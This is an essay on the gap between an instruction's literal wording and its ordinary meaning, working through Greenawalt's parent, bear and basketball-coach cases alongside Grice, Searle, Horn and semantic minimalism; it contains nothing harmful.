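# Literal Meaning and Ordinary Meaning in Following Instructions

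## What an instruction says, what it means, and what counts as following it

An instruction is a directive from someone with authority to someone expected to act on it. Examples include a parent's command, a coach's order, a shopping errand, the sign on a restaurant door and a statute. People who give instructions seldom list the exceptions. They count on the recipient to fill those in, and the recipient usually does so without noticing. Difficulties begin when the literal meaning of the words differs from how they would most likely be understood. Philosophers of language study this difference because it bears on how sentences carry meaning, and legal theorists study it because judges have to decide cases that depend on it.

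In *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, the Columbia law professor Kent Greenawalt (1997) gives the example of a parent who tells a teenager, "Don't go out at night. Being out at night means trouble." We can ask what the words literally mean, what the parent meant by them, and what the teenager should do. On most nights the answer to all three questions is that she should stay home, so nobody has a reason to separate them. Then the house catches fire at two in the morning. Taken literally, the words still forbid her to go out, but hardly anyone would claim that the parent meant her to stay inside, and nobody doubts that she should leave.

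The verb "mean" makes these questions easier to confuse because it has several senses. As Greenawalt points out, the parent *means* that the teenager should stay in from early evening until shortly before sunrise, *means* to keep her away from drugs, and thinks that being out at night *means* trouble, as clouds mean rain. The first is the content of the instruction, the second is the parent's reason for giving it, and the third is a belief about the world that the parent could hold without instructing anyone.

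### Four notions that can come apart

*Literal meaning* is what the words mean by their conventional senses and grammar, without any unstated qualification. As a review on the legal website Jotwell explains, a reader can work it out from the individual terms and how they fit together, ignoring the circumstances. *Speaker's meaning* is what the person giving the instruction intended to convey. *Ordinary meaning* is what a reasonable hearer who knows the situation would take the instruction to convey. *Purpose* is the goal behind the instruction, as distinct from the act it names.

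With a little more detail, all four differ. Suppose the parent worries about drugs at weekend parties and was thinking only of Fridays and Saturdays when speaking, but gave the teenager no hint of this.

| What happens | Literal meaning | Ordinary meaning | Speaker's meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She runs out of a burning house at 2 a.m. | conflict | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict |
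| She goes to choir practice on a Wednesday night | conflict | conflict | no conflict | no conflict |
| She goes to a Saturday party where nobody has drugs | conflict | conflict | conflict | no conflict |
| A friend brings drugs to the house after school | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict | conflict |

Choir practice is the awkward case because the teenager cannot know what the parent intended, and a reasonable hearer in her place would conclude that weekday evenings were off limits too. If the parent later says "I only meant weekends", that may be a true report of the intention, but the teenager was still right to understand the instruction differently. The friend with the drugs shows that an instruction's purpose can differ from what it conveys. Letting him in at four in the afternoon may defeat the parent's purpose, but it isn't going out at night. A purpose can also be described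 narrowly or broadly. "Keep her away from drugs" and "keep her safe" both describe the parent's goal, but only the second covers the danger of an icy road.

### What a sentence says and what someone asserts with it

Literal and ordinary meaning differ so often because speakers routinely assert more than their words literally mean. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* describes this with two terms from the philosophy of language. A sentence's *semantic content* depends only on the conventional meanings of its words and the rules of syntax. It is roughly what a person would get by looking up each word in a dictionary and combining the definitions. *Asserted content* is the complete proposition that a speaker puts forward by uttering the sentence on a particular occasion. When a man invited to a party answers, "I have nothing to wear," he asserts that he has nothing suitable for the party.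 The semantic content is only that he has nothing to wear, in some sense or other. A man who says the same sentence after stepping out of a locker-room shower and finding his clothes gone asserts that he has nothing to wear at all.

Context can add to or narrow what a speaker uses a sentence to convey, which philosophers call *pragmatic enrichment*. Someone who says "I haven't had any breakfast" normally means that they haven't had any yet today. Someone who says "You're not going to die" to a person with a scraped knee means that the scrape won't kill them. The words still limit what a speaker can convey, since a speaker of standard English can't use "I have nothing to wear" to report the result of a football game in any context.

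The asserted content may be determined by what the speaker intended, or by what a reasonable hearer would infer that the speaker intended, given beliefs about the setting, the speaker's reasons for speaking, common usage and the norms of conversation. For instructions, the first is the speaker's meaning and the second is the ordinary meaning. Purpose is evidence here, because a hearer who knows why the speaker is speaking can better tell what the speaker is trying to communicate.

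Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers make such inferences. He observed that conversation is normally cooperative. Under his *cooperative principle*, each participant should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. The principle covers more specific maxims: give enough information and no more, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Hearers assume that a speaker is following the principle and use that assumption to work out what the speaker must be conveying. Grice compared this with practical help, where someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. He framed the maxims for exchanging information but added that they would need to be broadened to cover directing what other people do, which includes giving instructions. By that standard, a parent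 who leaves out house fires has not been careless, because a list of emergencies would be more than the occasion requires and the parent can trust the teenager to know that.

### Two uses of "ordinary meaning"

People sometimes use the phrase "ordinary meaning" for how speakers of a language generally use certain words, and sometimes for how a reasonable hearer would understand them in a particular situation. The two can differ. In another of Greenawalt's examples, an adult says "Never cross the highway in front of our house" to a four-year-old boy and, separately, to a fourteen-year-old girl. The girl may reasonably suppose that if she sees the boy running across the highway, she should go after him. The boy may conclude that the rule has no exceptions, and that if something bad is happening he should go and tell a grown-up. General usage doesn't explain this difference. The example also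 shows that attention to context can make an instruction stricter, as it does for the boy.

Lawyers tend to interpret words by their general use. Marco Basile (2024), in *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, defines a statute's ordinary meaning as what its text would convey to a reasonable user of English in everyday communication. He stresses that this setting is imaginary, since legislatures do not pass laws in everyday communication. He also finds the category notoriously fuzzy. Courts have not settled whether "fruit" covers everything that fits the common definition, including tomatoes, or only the examples that readily come to mind. They also have not settled whether the reasonable reader is a layperson or a lawyer, or how much background that reader has. Basile counts at least eight permutations of these choices.

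Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), treat ordinary meaning as an empirical question and propose computer searches of large bodies of text to find the sense a word most likely has in a given linguistic context. Such searches could show how people use "island", but it is less certain that they show what a particular document conveys. One of Basile's cases gives a reason for doubt. A statute defines the reservation of the Penobscot Nation, in Maine, by reference to "the islands in the Penobscot River". An island ordinarily does not include the water around it, but a neighboring provision guarantees fishing rights within the reservation, and there is nowhere on the islands to fish. This gives a reader grounds to question the everyday sense, although the federal appeals court enforced it.

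For someone who has to carry out an instruction, understanding it in the situation matters more. The teenager wants to know what her parent has just told her, not what most English speakers mean by "go out".

### Complying, departing and disobeying

A person who understands an instruction can respond in ways other than obeying or disobeying it. Greenawalt (1997) distinguishes these responses in *From the Bottom Up*, an article about how people carry out informal instructions. A basketball coach whose team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left tells the players not to shoot and to run out the clock. Players who pass and dribble comply, while a player who tries a shot of ordinary difficulty disobeys. Then Cheryl, unguarded under the basket, takes a shot she nearly always makes. If she understands that the coach meant no shots at all, she has disobeyed, but if she reasonably and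 correctly perceives that the coach was not talking about shots this easy, she has *departed* from the instruction without disobeying it.

Greenawalt does not think Cheryl has carried out the instruction in this second case. She did what any player would ordinarily do, and the order gave her no more reason to do it than if the coach had never addressed the situation. Her shot would count as compliance only if the coach had made clear on earlier occasions that "Don't shoot" always allows very easy shots.

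Whether Cheryl was justified is a separate question. She might admit that she knew the coach meant no shots at all, but argue that she was certain to score and wanted the team to win. She would still have disobeyed, but her defence would appeal to the coach's own goal.

An appendix to the article considers recipients who, unlike Cheryl so far, are wrong about what an instruction asks of them. Someone may believe she is disobeying when, unknown to her, the circumstances warrant not following the instruction. One could say that she intended to disobey but only departed, or that she disobeyed although there were good grounds for departing. Greenawalt leans toward the first description, because people do not usually speak of disobedience unless someone fails to do what the instruction calls for. He concedes that a parent might still tell a child she had disobeyed if she meant to disobey but had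 misunderstood the instruction. The teenager who sneaks off to choir practice is in that position, because she thinks she is breaking a rule that the parent never intended for Wednesdays. Whether she broke it depends on whether speaker's meaning or ordinary meaning determines what the rule was, and choosing between the words "depart" and "disobey" does not settle that question.

In the opposite mistake, the recipient wrongly believes she has good reason not to be guided by the instruction. "Disobeyed" suggests a conscious refusal, and "departed" suggests that she had a warrant. Greenawalt instead says she "failed to comply", innocently if her belief was reasonable given the information she had, and mistakenly if it was not. People do sort conduct this way. A coach may bench a player for defying her but only talk to one who misunderstood her.

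### Why Greenawalt starts with performance

*From the Bottom Up* is named for its method. Greenawalt begins with directives from parents to nannies, coaches to athletes, directors to actors and clients to lawyers, and leaves statutes for later. The recipients in his cases have a duty to follow the instruction and can grasp its aims to some degree, which excludes a very small child who knows only that he must never cross the road. These examples let readers think about interpretation without taking sides over particular judges or political causes. Greenawalt does not expect his conclusions to apply unchanged to law, because a legislature has many members and legal rules involve officials who enforce them as well as people who must obey them.

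His central term is *faithful performance*, meaning what a recipient who respects the speaker's authority should do in response to an instruction. This is not always what the speaker wants. A good result isn't enough either, since a person can do the desirable thing for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Sometimes more than one act would be faithful.

Greenawalt first works out what a faithful recipient of an instruction would do, then checks whether any account of meaning fits. He starts there because a person given an instruction wants to know what to do, and lawyers care about meaning largely because they suppose that people should apply rules according to it. He grants that one could instead start with a single account of meaning, such as the speaker's intention, and treat everything else the recipient should consider as separate from meaning. He tentatively concludes that no single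 account fits every case comfortably. A weakness of this method is that it relies on what careful speakers would say about each case, and someone who has already decided that the teenager may leave the burning house will be tempted to read that permission into the words.

### The strict literalist position

Strict literalists hold that an instruction means what its words literally mean, even if no one intended or understood it that way. Their view concerns only meaning and leaves open what people should do. A literalist such as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer can therefore say that the teenager who fled the fire broke the instruction and was right to break it.

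Literalism has real support. Two strangers who share nothing but a language can understand each other, so words must carry some meaning from one occasion to the next. Greenawalt, who rejects strict literalism, agrees that a visitor who reads "No living dog or cat is permitted in this house" knows what the owner forbids without knowing why. Literalism also requires anyone who sets the words aside to say so and give a reason, rather than claim that the words included the exception all along.

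Judges who accuse one another of literalism usually have a cruder doctrine in mind. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* defines "pure literalism" as the view that courts should look at semantic content alone. Nobody has ever held this view. A reader must at least know that a legislature wrote the words to make law. Basile adds that no court today would claim to read statutes literally, and neither would textualists, the judges who apply a statute as a reasonable reader would understand its text in context.

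Everyone agrees on what the teenager on the lawn at five past two should have done. The literalist says that she did not follow her parent's direction but had an excellent reason. Greenawalt asks why we shouldn't say instead that the direction never covered fires.

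## “Go to your room for fifteen minutes”: conditions an instruction leaves unstated

Greenawalt also describes a household emergency that is harder to foresee than a fire. A parent tells a child, "Go to your room and stay there for fifteen minutes," and while she is there a bear pushes in the window. The parent does not want her to stay. Greenawalt finds it awkward to say that the instruction means she should stay, because anyone would want and expect her to leave. A cautious parent might mention fires, but no parent would mention bears, since doing so would only frighten the child. The instruction therefore has an unstated limit that the parent had no reason to include.

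### The argument from unqualified prescription

The bear supports an argument against strict literalism that Greenawalt gives in a few sentences. With its steps separated, it goes like this:

1. People commonly give instructions without stating any qualifications.
2. Speaker and hearer nevertheless both assume that the instruction has limits.
3. The literal meaning of the words leaves those limits out.
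4. So if an instruction always meant what its words literally mean, it would sometimes call for conduct that the speaker did not intend to call for and that no reasonable hearer would understand it to call for.
5. An instruction does not mean something that nobody intended and nobody would understand by it.
6. Therefore an instruction does not always mean what its words literally mean.

The first premise is an observation about how people talk, and everyday experience confirms it. The third follows from the definition of literal meaning. The second is less secure than it sounds, because it is unclear how a parent who has never thought about bears can have assumed anything about them.

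A strict literalist will deny the fifth premise, with some reason, because words can have meanings that nobody present has noticed. "I saw her duck" can mean that the speaker saw a bird even if everyone in the room is thinking about a low doorway. But that example is about a sentence, while the premise is about an instruction, which one person gives another on a particular occasion to get her to do something. If the instruction required the child to stay with the bear, then neither the parent nor the child knew that the parent had given that order.

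That is possible. People sign contracts whose clauses turn out to have effects neither side foresaw, and one reason for holding them to the text is that banks, buyers and other outsiders rely on it. Nobody outside the family relies on what the parent told the child, so it is hard to see why a meaning neither of them noticed should count as what the instruction meant. The fifth premise is strong between parent and child, and weaker where strangers have to rely on the text.

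The conclusion does not settle how badly the literal meaning must fit before something else replaces it. It also does not favor speaker's meaning over ordinary meaning, since the parent and any reasonable hearer agree about the bear.

### Whether the child has disobeyed

A child sent to her room for fifteen minutes leaves after six because she is in danger. There are three ways to describe what she did. Perhaps an exception for danger was part of what the parent said, so that the whole instruction was something like "stay there unless you're in danger." Perhaps the instruction did not address a situation like this one. Or perhaps it did, but the danger overrode it, as Schauer would put it.

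What the child should do does not show whether the instruction covers the case, because a bear is a strong reason to depart from it on either view. Even a slight reason may not distinguish the two views. Greenawalt points out that someone who thinks a rule does not cover a case gives it no force there, and so will act on even a slight reason to do otherwise. Someone who thinks the rule does cover the case might wait for a strong reason, but Greenawalt adds that a follower of Schauer could give a rule very little force where applying it would be absurd, and would then behave in the same way.

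A better test is whether the child has disobeyed and owes the parent an excuse. If the instruction covered the case of the bear, she broke it and must justify doing so, even if she has a good justification. Otherwise, she has nothing to justify.

When the parent finds her in the hall and asks why she isn't in her room, she will say that there is a bear. She would have to report this on any of the three descriptions, because the parent doesn't know about the bear yet, even though her answer looks like an excuse. The parent's reaction is what matters, and no sensible parent would reply, "In that case I forgive you," or even, "In that case you were right to disobey me."

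The literalist can answer that people avoid the word "disobey" here only because it suggests blame, and the child is blameless. We can test this with a case in which she is still blameless but the instruction plainly applies. The parent says, "Don't come out even if your brother hurts himself. I'll see to him." The brother falls and screams, the parent has gone into the garden and can't hear, and the girl goes to help. Most people would readily say that she disobeyed and was right to. So blamelessness alone does not explain why "disobeyed" sounds odd in the case of the bear. The simplest alternative explanation is that the instruction there did not require her to stay.

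Children's behavior supports the same conclusion. A child who needs the toilet ten minutes into her punishment will usually shout down to ask, which suggests she thinks that the instruction covers the trip and that only the parent can make an exception. If she asked whether she could come out because of a bear, the parent would conclude that she had misunderstood something. These judgments about what people would naturally say are consistent with each other, though a convinced literalist may judge the cases differently.

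Choosing between the other two descriptions is harder. If the exception was part of what the father said, the child should be able to report it. But if someone asked her, "Did your father say you could come out if it was dangerous?", she would have to say no. In Greenawalt's terms, she has departed from the instruction, as Cheryl may have done with her easy shot.

Some linguistic theories treat the condition as part of the instruction itself. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, treats the content of every imperative as conditional. On this account, "Stay there" expresses a property that the hearer would gain if she carried out the direction "under the applicable conditions". The goals that speaker and hearer openly share influence how they understand an instruction, and a parent and child share the goal of keeping the child alive.

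One can agree both with Roberts that the condition belongs to the instruction's content and with Greenawalt that the child who runs has departed from the instruction without disobeying it. The instruction can be read as "In ordinary conditions, stay there," which doesn't apply once conditions stop being ordinary. Unlike "Stay there unless you are in danger, in which case you may leave," this reading doesn't include a permission the parent never gave. The instruction doesn't address the danger, but that doesn't make it incomplete, just as a map of Paris isn't incomplete for leaving out Lyon.

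### Quantifiers and missing phrases

If the condition is part of what the parent conveyed, it must come from something other than the words. Linguists have a well-developed account of one kind of unstated limit. Words such as "everyone", "all" and "nothing" are *quantifiers*, which express how much of some group a statement is about. Speakers usually rely on context to identify the group. A teacher who counts heads on a bus and says "Everyone is here" means everyone in the class. A bank robber who shouts "Nobody move!" means nobody in the bank. Greenawalt reports the linguist Michael Geis's view that words like "all" are virtually always *restricted quantifiers* of this sort.

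This can't be extended to rules just by shrinking the group, as Horn (1995) shows in *Vehicles of Meaning*. Suppose a city bans all vehicles from a park, and an ambulance has to cross it with a gravely injured patient. Reading "all vehicles" as "all vehicles other than ambulances" would let the ambulance through. But it would also exempt an off-duty ambulance whose driver is taking her date to a quiet spot behind the shrubbery, which deserves no exemption even if it is the same ambulance. Whether the ban applies depends on the reasons and circumstances of the trip, so no list of exempt vehicles will give the right answer.

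The same problem arises with the child told to stay in her room for fifteen minutes. The instruction covers all fifteen, and excluding the minutes with a bear in them does not explain why she may leave when a bear arrives in the seventh. That minute would have counted like any other if the bear had arrived in the twelfth, and the bear's arrival is the sort of circumstance the exclusion was supposed to explain.

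Horn proposes that the ordinance has an implicit qualifier, so people understand it to ban only *unauthorized* vehicles. Law or common sense determines which ones are unauthorized. This gives the right results for both trips, but Horn illustrates a problem with it using the commandment "Thou shalt not kill". Does it forbid swatting a mosquito, or killing in self-defense or in war? The rest of the Old Testament evidently warrants many exceptions. Allowing for them turns the commandment into "Thou shalt not kill unless thou art permitted to do so", which is true but doesn't tell anyone what to do.

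"Stay in your room unless you have a good enough reason to leave" has the same defect. It is also a poor punishment, because it invites the child to judge her own reasons. An implicit qualifier of this kind allows for exceptions, but the child needs some other way of knowing what they are.

Pragmatic enrichment handles some unstated conditions better than others, because context supplies a definite phrase for them. In "You're not going to die", said to a child with a cut finger, the missing phrase is "from this cut". *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* puts such additions in square brackets. Most people who say that Sally and Karla went to Chicago mean that they went [together], and most who say that Aiden was late and his boss fired him mean that he was fired [because he was late]. Brackets suit these additions because they are short and competent hearers would all fill them in more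 or less the same way.

Some of the enrichment in the parent's instruction is of this manageable kind. The fifteen minutes begin when the child gets to her room, and she must stay there continuously. The condition that excludes the bear is different, because hearers might fill in the brackets with phrases that aren't equivalent. One might write "unless you are in danger" and another "unless something extraordinary happens". If the child's grandmother turns up unannounced from Australia, that is extraordinary but not dangerous. Both hearers would be sure that the bear is excluded, even though they hadn't agreed on a phrase that excludes it.

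Grice gave a test that helps show whether a condition is part of what the words mean. If hearers infer something only from the fact that a speaker said the words, the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "Stay in your room for fifteen minutes, even if a bear comes in" would be alarming to tell a child, but it is not contradictory. The unstated condition is therefore not part of the meaning of "stay", and the literalist is right about what the word means.

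Ruling out some unstated exceptions to an instruction still leaves others. In Greenawalt's highway example, the parent might tell the four-year-old, "I mean never." That rules out many exceptions the boy might have thought of, but it does not mean he should struggle free from a firefighter leading him across the road from a burning house.

### Searle's hamburger and the unfinished list

In *Literal meaning*, the philosopher John Searle (1978) argued that for most ordinary sentences, a speaker cannot put every condition into words. He was arguing against the view that a sentence has a literal meaning independent of any context. His first example was "The cat is on the mat", which seems not to depend on context. He imagined the cat and the mat touching in the usual way but floating in outer space. Without gravity neither is above the other, so it isn't clear whether the cat is on the mat.

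Adding "at or near the surface of the earth" to the meaning of "The cat is on the mat" doesn't help. Passengers strapped into a spaceship might see pairs of cats and mats drift past the window, some with the cat above the mat and others with the mat above the cat. One passenger could then say, quite literally, that a particular cat is on its mat, but the extra condition would make that remark false or meaningless. So no single set of conditions suits every literal use of the sentence.

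Orders have *obedience conditions*, which are what has to happen for someone to have obeyed, just as statements have truth conditions. Searle imagines going into a restaurant determined to say exactly and literally what he means. He asks for a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard and not much relish. The waiter brings one inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that would take a jackhammer to open. In another version, the kitchen makes a hamburger a mile wide and delivers it by smashing down the restaurant wall and sliding the edge in. Searle thinks nobody has obeyed his order in either case.

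He thinks he didn't need to add that he wanted no plastic and nothing a mile wide, because if speakers had to add such conditions, nobody could ever say what they meant. He argues that the additions would never be complete, because the assumptions behind an order are indefinite in number and any sentence that states one of them depends on further assumptions to be understood.

A parent could add an exception for bears, but "Stay in your room unless a bear comes in" leaves out fires, gas leaks, burglars and a collapsing ceiling. A general clause, "unless you are in danger", covers all of these, but the child then has to know what counts as danger. She might include a spider that frightens her, or the danger of failing tomorrow's spelling test. If the parent specifies "serious physical danger", the clause doesn't let her leave when her brother is trapped, yet taken literally it does let her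 leave to avoid the long-term health risks of sitting still. Nobody would read it that last way, because people bring to the new clause the same unstated understanding it was meant to replace.

Searle's other order, "Shut the door", shows that listing the obvious background does not settle what counts as obeying even a simple instruction. We picture a room with an open door that swings into its frame and latches. Suppose we write all of that into the order. The hearer could still cut the door out of the wall, together with its frame, hinges and latch, stand it all in the middle of the room and click the door shut. The room would still have walls and the door would be in its frame, but we would probably say that the hearer had not done as we asked, because there would be a large hole in the wall. As with the cat, though, we can easily imagine a setting where we would say that the hearer had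 obeyed, such as a workshop where someone is testing the latch.

These examples are the reverse of the one with the bear. The waiter does what the words describe but fails to carry out the order, while the child does not do what the words describe but has not failed to follow the instruction. Searle's hamburger example directly supports only the claim about the waiter. His discussion of "Shut the door" is also relevant to the child, because he imagines a speaker and hearer afloat in mid-ocean with a loose door and suggests that the order no longer applies there. That is close to saying that the parent's instruction does not apply to a room with a bear in it.

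Searle warns that his cases are so strange that it is hard to trust our intuitions about them. He also leaves open whether someone could write down, once and for all, everything that people take for granted in using a language. His argument is against doing this sentence by sentence, which is the only way a parent giving an instruction could do it.

He also accepts that sentences have literal meanings, but only relative to a background of assumptions. He compares this with motion, which is real even though a body moves only relative to a frame of reference. On his view, the diner who gets the block of plastic has not spoken loosely or left anything out.

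Greenawalt argues that an instruction's literal meaning, with no unstated qualifications, is often not what the instruction means. If Searle is right, most instructions have no such unqualified literal meaning. Greenawalt cites Searle for an attempt to separate the general background that figures in literal meaning from the particular circumstances that do not. A literalist could accept that division and count gravity as background and the bear as a particular circumstance. But the literalist would then be relying on more than the words, and would have to explain why the line falls there.

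### Limits that never crossed anyone's mind

On Searle's account, the parent doesn't have a complete list of conditions in mind either, because beliefs, desires and expectations depend on unstated assumptions just as sentences do. Someone who orders a medium-rare hamburger hasn't listed the absence of plastic in their expectation any more than in the order. Appealing to what the speaker intended therefore doesn't supply the missing clauses.

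Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a similar point more briefly in a remark printed with section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person asks another to teach the children a game. The second teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the first person must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He need not have thought of it, or had any particular game in mind, for "I didn't mean that" to be true.

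This removes the puzzle about the argument's second premise. People can assume a limit without having thought of it, just as someone who sits down assumes the chair will hold, usually without thinking about chairs. The parent wants the child to be safe and knows that bears are dangerous, which is enough for the parent to assume the limit before anyone mentions a bear. If assuming a limit required thinking of it, the premise would be false of the bear and of nearly every other case the argument needs.

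If speakers can mean things they never thought of, they could add exclusions afterward and claim to have meant them all along. A parent who asked for a game and comes home to find the children playing cards might say, "I meant something outdoors." One check is to imagine the hearer asking beforehand. "Do you mean that I could teach them to gamble?" would get the answer "Of course not", as the hearer could have predicted. But "Do you mean an outdoor game?" might get the answer "Yes, now that you mention it", which nobody could have predicted. Greenawalt applies a version of this check to blackjack played for money. He thinks the context of such a request excludes it if we are sure that the parent's answer to the first question would have excluded it.

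The check also separates limits an instruction already had from changes the speaker would have been willing to make. If a friend had come to the door with ice cream five minutes into the punishment, the parent might have relented. The child can't treat that possibility as a limit on the instruction and come downstairs. She may guess correctly that the parent would say yes, but that would be a new decision for the parent to make.

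*The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is a set of invented judicial opinions about trapped cavers who killed and ate one of their party. One judge writes that a servant told to "drop everything and come running" knows her master has overlooked the possibility that she might be rescuing the baby from the rain barrel at that moment. The judge wants courts to read statutes with as much sense as the servant.

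"Everything" is a quantifier, and the master presumably meant it to cover whatever chores she had in hand. But Horn's difficulty with the ambulance applies here too. Lifting the baby out of the bath at the end of an ordinary evening might well be a chore to break off once the baby was safely down, while lifting it out of the rain barrel is not. The difference depends on what would happen to the baby if she came at once, which can't be inferred from the word "everything".

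"Overlooked" is a slightly odd word for what the master did, because it suggests a mistake that the servant has to correct. It suits the judge, who wants courts to correct the oversights of legislatures. But even if the master had thought of the rain barrel, he would have shouted the same thing, because it is quicker than any version with an exception for babies and he can count on the servant to supply the exception. She can finish the rescue first without supposing that he worded his order badly. A court that departs from a statute because the legislature failed to foresee something is often in a different position, since a legislature has time to draft and might well have chosen other words had it foreseen the problem.

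### Keeping a thin literal meaning

Some philosophers of language reply that arguments like Searle's confuse what a sentence means with what people use it to do. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), and Emma Borg, in *Minimal Semantics* (2004), defend *semantic minimalism*. On this view, context affects a sentence's content only in the few ways that grammar and vocabulary require, as with words like "I", "today" and "that". Once context settles what those words refer to, the sentence has a complete content, though often an unspecific one. "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat is on the mat, in space as anywhere else. A minimalist can say that any hesitation over the floating cat is about what a speaker would be trying to tell us, or about what it takes for one thing to be on another, and that neither doubt shows that the sentence lacks a content.

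The main attraction of a thin content is that it explains how people who know nothing of one another's circumstances can understand and repeat what they hear. A neighbor who hears "Stay there for fifteen minutes" through the wall understands something and can pass it on accurately without knowing who is speaking or why. Borg adds the psychological point that a hearer can recover the thin content from knowledge of the language, without working out what the speaker is thinking.

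Minimalists developed the view mainly for statements, but it extends naturally to orders. The child satisfies the thin content of the parent's instruction by being in her room for fifteen minutes, even if there is a bear in it. The waiter satisfies the thin content of Searle's order by handing over the block of plastic, since there is a hamburger inside. If this is right, Searle was too quick to build a background into literal meaning, and literalists can hold that literal meaning has no hidden conditions.

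Even if the sentence has that thin meaning, the *instruction* may not, and minimalists concede most of what Greenawalt's argument needs on this point. Borg separates the content of a sentence from what a speaker says by uttering it. Cappelen and Lepore hold that someone who utters a sentence says many things, and that the thin content is only one of them and may be one that nobody in the conversation cares about. On either view, knowing the thin content of "Stay there for fifteen minutes" is not enough to know what the parent told the child to do.

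Cappelen and Lepore's minimalism might offer a literalist some support, but it gives no reason to think the child had to obey the thin content rather than the richer one. If the thin content is among the things the parent said, then the parent told the child to stay without exception, and by running she failed to do at least one thing she was told. By the same reasoning, the parent also told her to stay under ordinary conditions, and she did nothing contrary to that. Similarly, the customer in Searle's restaurant can agree with the minimalist that the waiter has brought him a hamburger and still refuse to pay for it.

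## “Don’t shoot”: six accounts of what a coach's order means

Greenawalt's basketball case is harder than the case of the parent and the bear. The parent clearly wanted the child to get away, but people who know basketball well can disagree about what the coach wanted. Her team was three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and she told the players not to shoot and to run out the clock. Cheryl was then unguarded under the basket with a very easy shot.

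A team can score only when it has the ball, so the leading team can win by passing and dribbling until time expires. Shooting puts this plan at risk because the opponents may get the ball if the shot misses and will get it if the shot goes in. A basket from close range is worth two points, and one from behind a marked arc is worth three. How much Cheryl could gain or lose by shooting therefore depends on the score.

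| Lead before the shot | If Cheryl scores | If she misses and the opponents get the ball |
|---|---|---|
| One point | Leads by three; one long shot ties the game | Leads by one; any basket puts the opponents ahead |
| Three points | Leads by five; one long shot is not enough | Leads by three; one long shot ties the game |
| Five points | Leads by seven; the opponents must score at least three times | Leads by five; one long shot is not enough |

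When the team leads by three, a successful shot nearly settles the game. Holding the ball carries some risk, since the opponents may steal it. A sensible coach could want Cheryl either to shoot or to pass.

### What the coach might have had in mind

Greenawalt imagines a player asking the coach beforehand whether she meant to rule out even the easiest lay-up, a shot from right beside the basket. The coach might have said yes, no shots at all. She might have said that a player who was sure of an easy lay-up should take it. Or she might have said that she hadn't thought about lay-ups, and then made up her mind. In that last case her answer would be a new decision, like the parent's decision to relent over the ice cream.

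A coach may also want her players to think only about keeping the ball, and not to work their way toward the basket, but still hope that a player who finds herself alone there will have the sense to shoot. Greenawalt remarks that good coaches don't give players too much to think about when a game is tense. The coach therefore has a good reason not to mention the exception, even though she would be happy to see a player make it.

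To simplify the problem, Greenawalt supposes that Cheryl wants only to carry out the coach's wishes, whatever she thinks of the strategy, and that she is sure the coach had a definite wish about easy shots. He doesn't think subordinates should usually be so single-minded. He then considers six accounts of what the order means. In the first five, its meaning depends on its literal language, general use, the coach's intention, a reasonable person's understanding, or the most perceptive person's understanding. In the sixth, its meaning doesn't settle Cheryl's choice.

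### The words, and whether a foul shot is a shot

If the order has its literal meaning, "Don't shoot" rules out every shot and Cheryl should keep the ball. An advantage of this reading is that even a player who joined the team that morning could reach it. But people often leave obvious limits out of their instructions, as in the bear example.

A more moderate literalist might say that an order has its literal meaning except where that would be obviously out of place. A coach could sensibly want her players to take no shots at all, so this exception doesn't change the result in Cheryl's case. Greenawalt objects that, on this view, the order would mean "take no shots at all" even if the coach had intended to allow lay-ups and every player had understood her that way.

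It is also unclear whether "Don't shoot," taken literally, covers foul shots, which a player takes unopposed from a marked line for one point each. A team that is losing near the end will often foul on purpose, for instance by grabbing the player with the ball. This stops the clock and can give the other team foul shots. The coach certainly doesn't want her players to refuse them, which teams could do many years ago, but her order, taken literally, may require it.

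Players talk about "shooting" fouls, so someone working from a dictionary might well conclude that "Don't shoot" covers foul shots. Greenawalt disagrees. He thinks the order is so self-evidently limited to shots in ordinary play that its literal meaning covers only those. But a limit that is self-evident to people who know basketball looks very much like an unstated condition, which literal meaning is supposed to leave out. Everyone on a professional team may find it just as self-evident that a player alone under the basket should shoot, so it is hard to see why the literal meaning excludes foul shots but includes lay-ups.

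One could reply that "shoot" has a narrower sense when coaches talk about running out the clock, and that choosing a sense is different from adding a condition. This reply has some merit, since no one thinks the coach is talking about photographs. But the players know which sense she means because they know what is happening in the game. A literalist who excludes foul shots this way has already used the context, and needs a reason to stop using it when Cheryl gets the ball.

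### General use and the pressure towards specific context

Perhaps the order means what people generally convey by such words. This gives more natural results, because the order then doesn't cover foul shots or anything else no coach would want to forbid. Cheryl would ask what coaches usually mean when they say "Don't shoot" late in a game they are winning.

The players' skill and the score make it hard for her to answer. A coach of young, inexperienced players probably wants no shots at all, while a professional coach knows that her players rarely miss easy shots and can judge which ones are easy. If the team leads by one, the opponents can tie the game with a long shot even after a successful lay-up, so the coach is more likely to mean that nobody should shoot. If the team leads by five, two more points help considerably and the opponents can't tie quickly.

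Cheryl could therefore ask only about teams of similar ability with a similar lead. But then she might as well consider how well the opponents shoot from long range, or whether the coach is cautious, until she is asking about this coach and this team and no longer about general use. Greenawalt calls this "the pressure towards specific context". Each added detail makes the answer more accurate, and the idea of general use gives no reason to stop at any particular one.

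Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. A man's chance of reaching eighty differs according to whether we class him with all men, with smokers or with Swedish smokers who run marathons. An insurer stops narrowing the class at some point because data are scarce and questionnaires cost money. There can be practical reasons to stop with instructions too, since someone who writes a rule for thousands of strangers can't expect them to know much about her. But Cheryl knows her coach, and she would have to ignore something useful if she stopped at a broader class of coaches. Greenawalt allows that what most coaches would want may be evidence of what hers wants, but Cheryl won't treat it as her final guide.

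### The coach's intention

The simplest account that fits Cheryl's task is that the order means what the coach intended. Cheryl can only estimate this, though people often judge one another's intentions quite reliably. She couldn't be certain even if she asked the coach afterward, because the coach might lie, misremember or shade the truth without realizing it. For example, a coach who never thought about lay-ups may well shout "I told you not to shoot!" after someone misses one.

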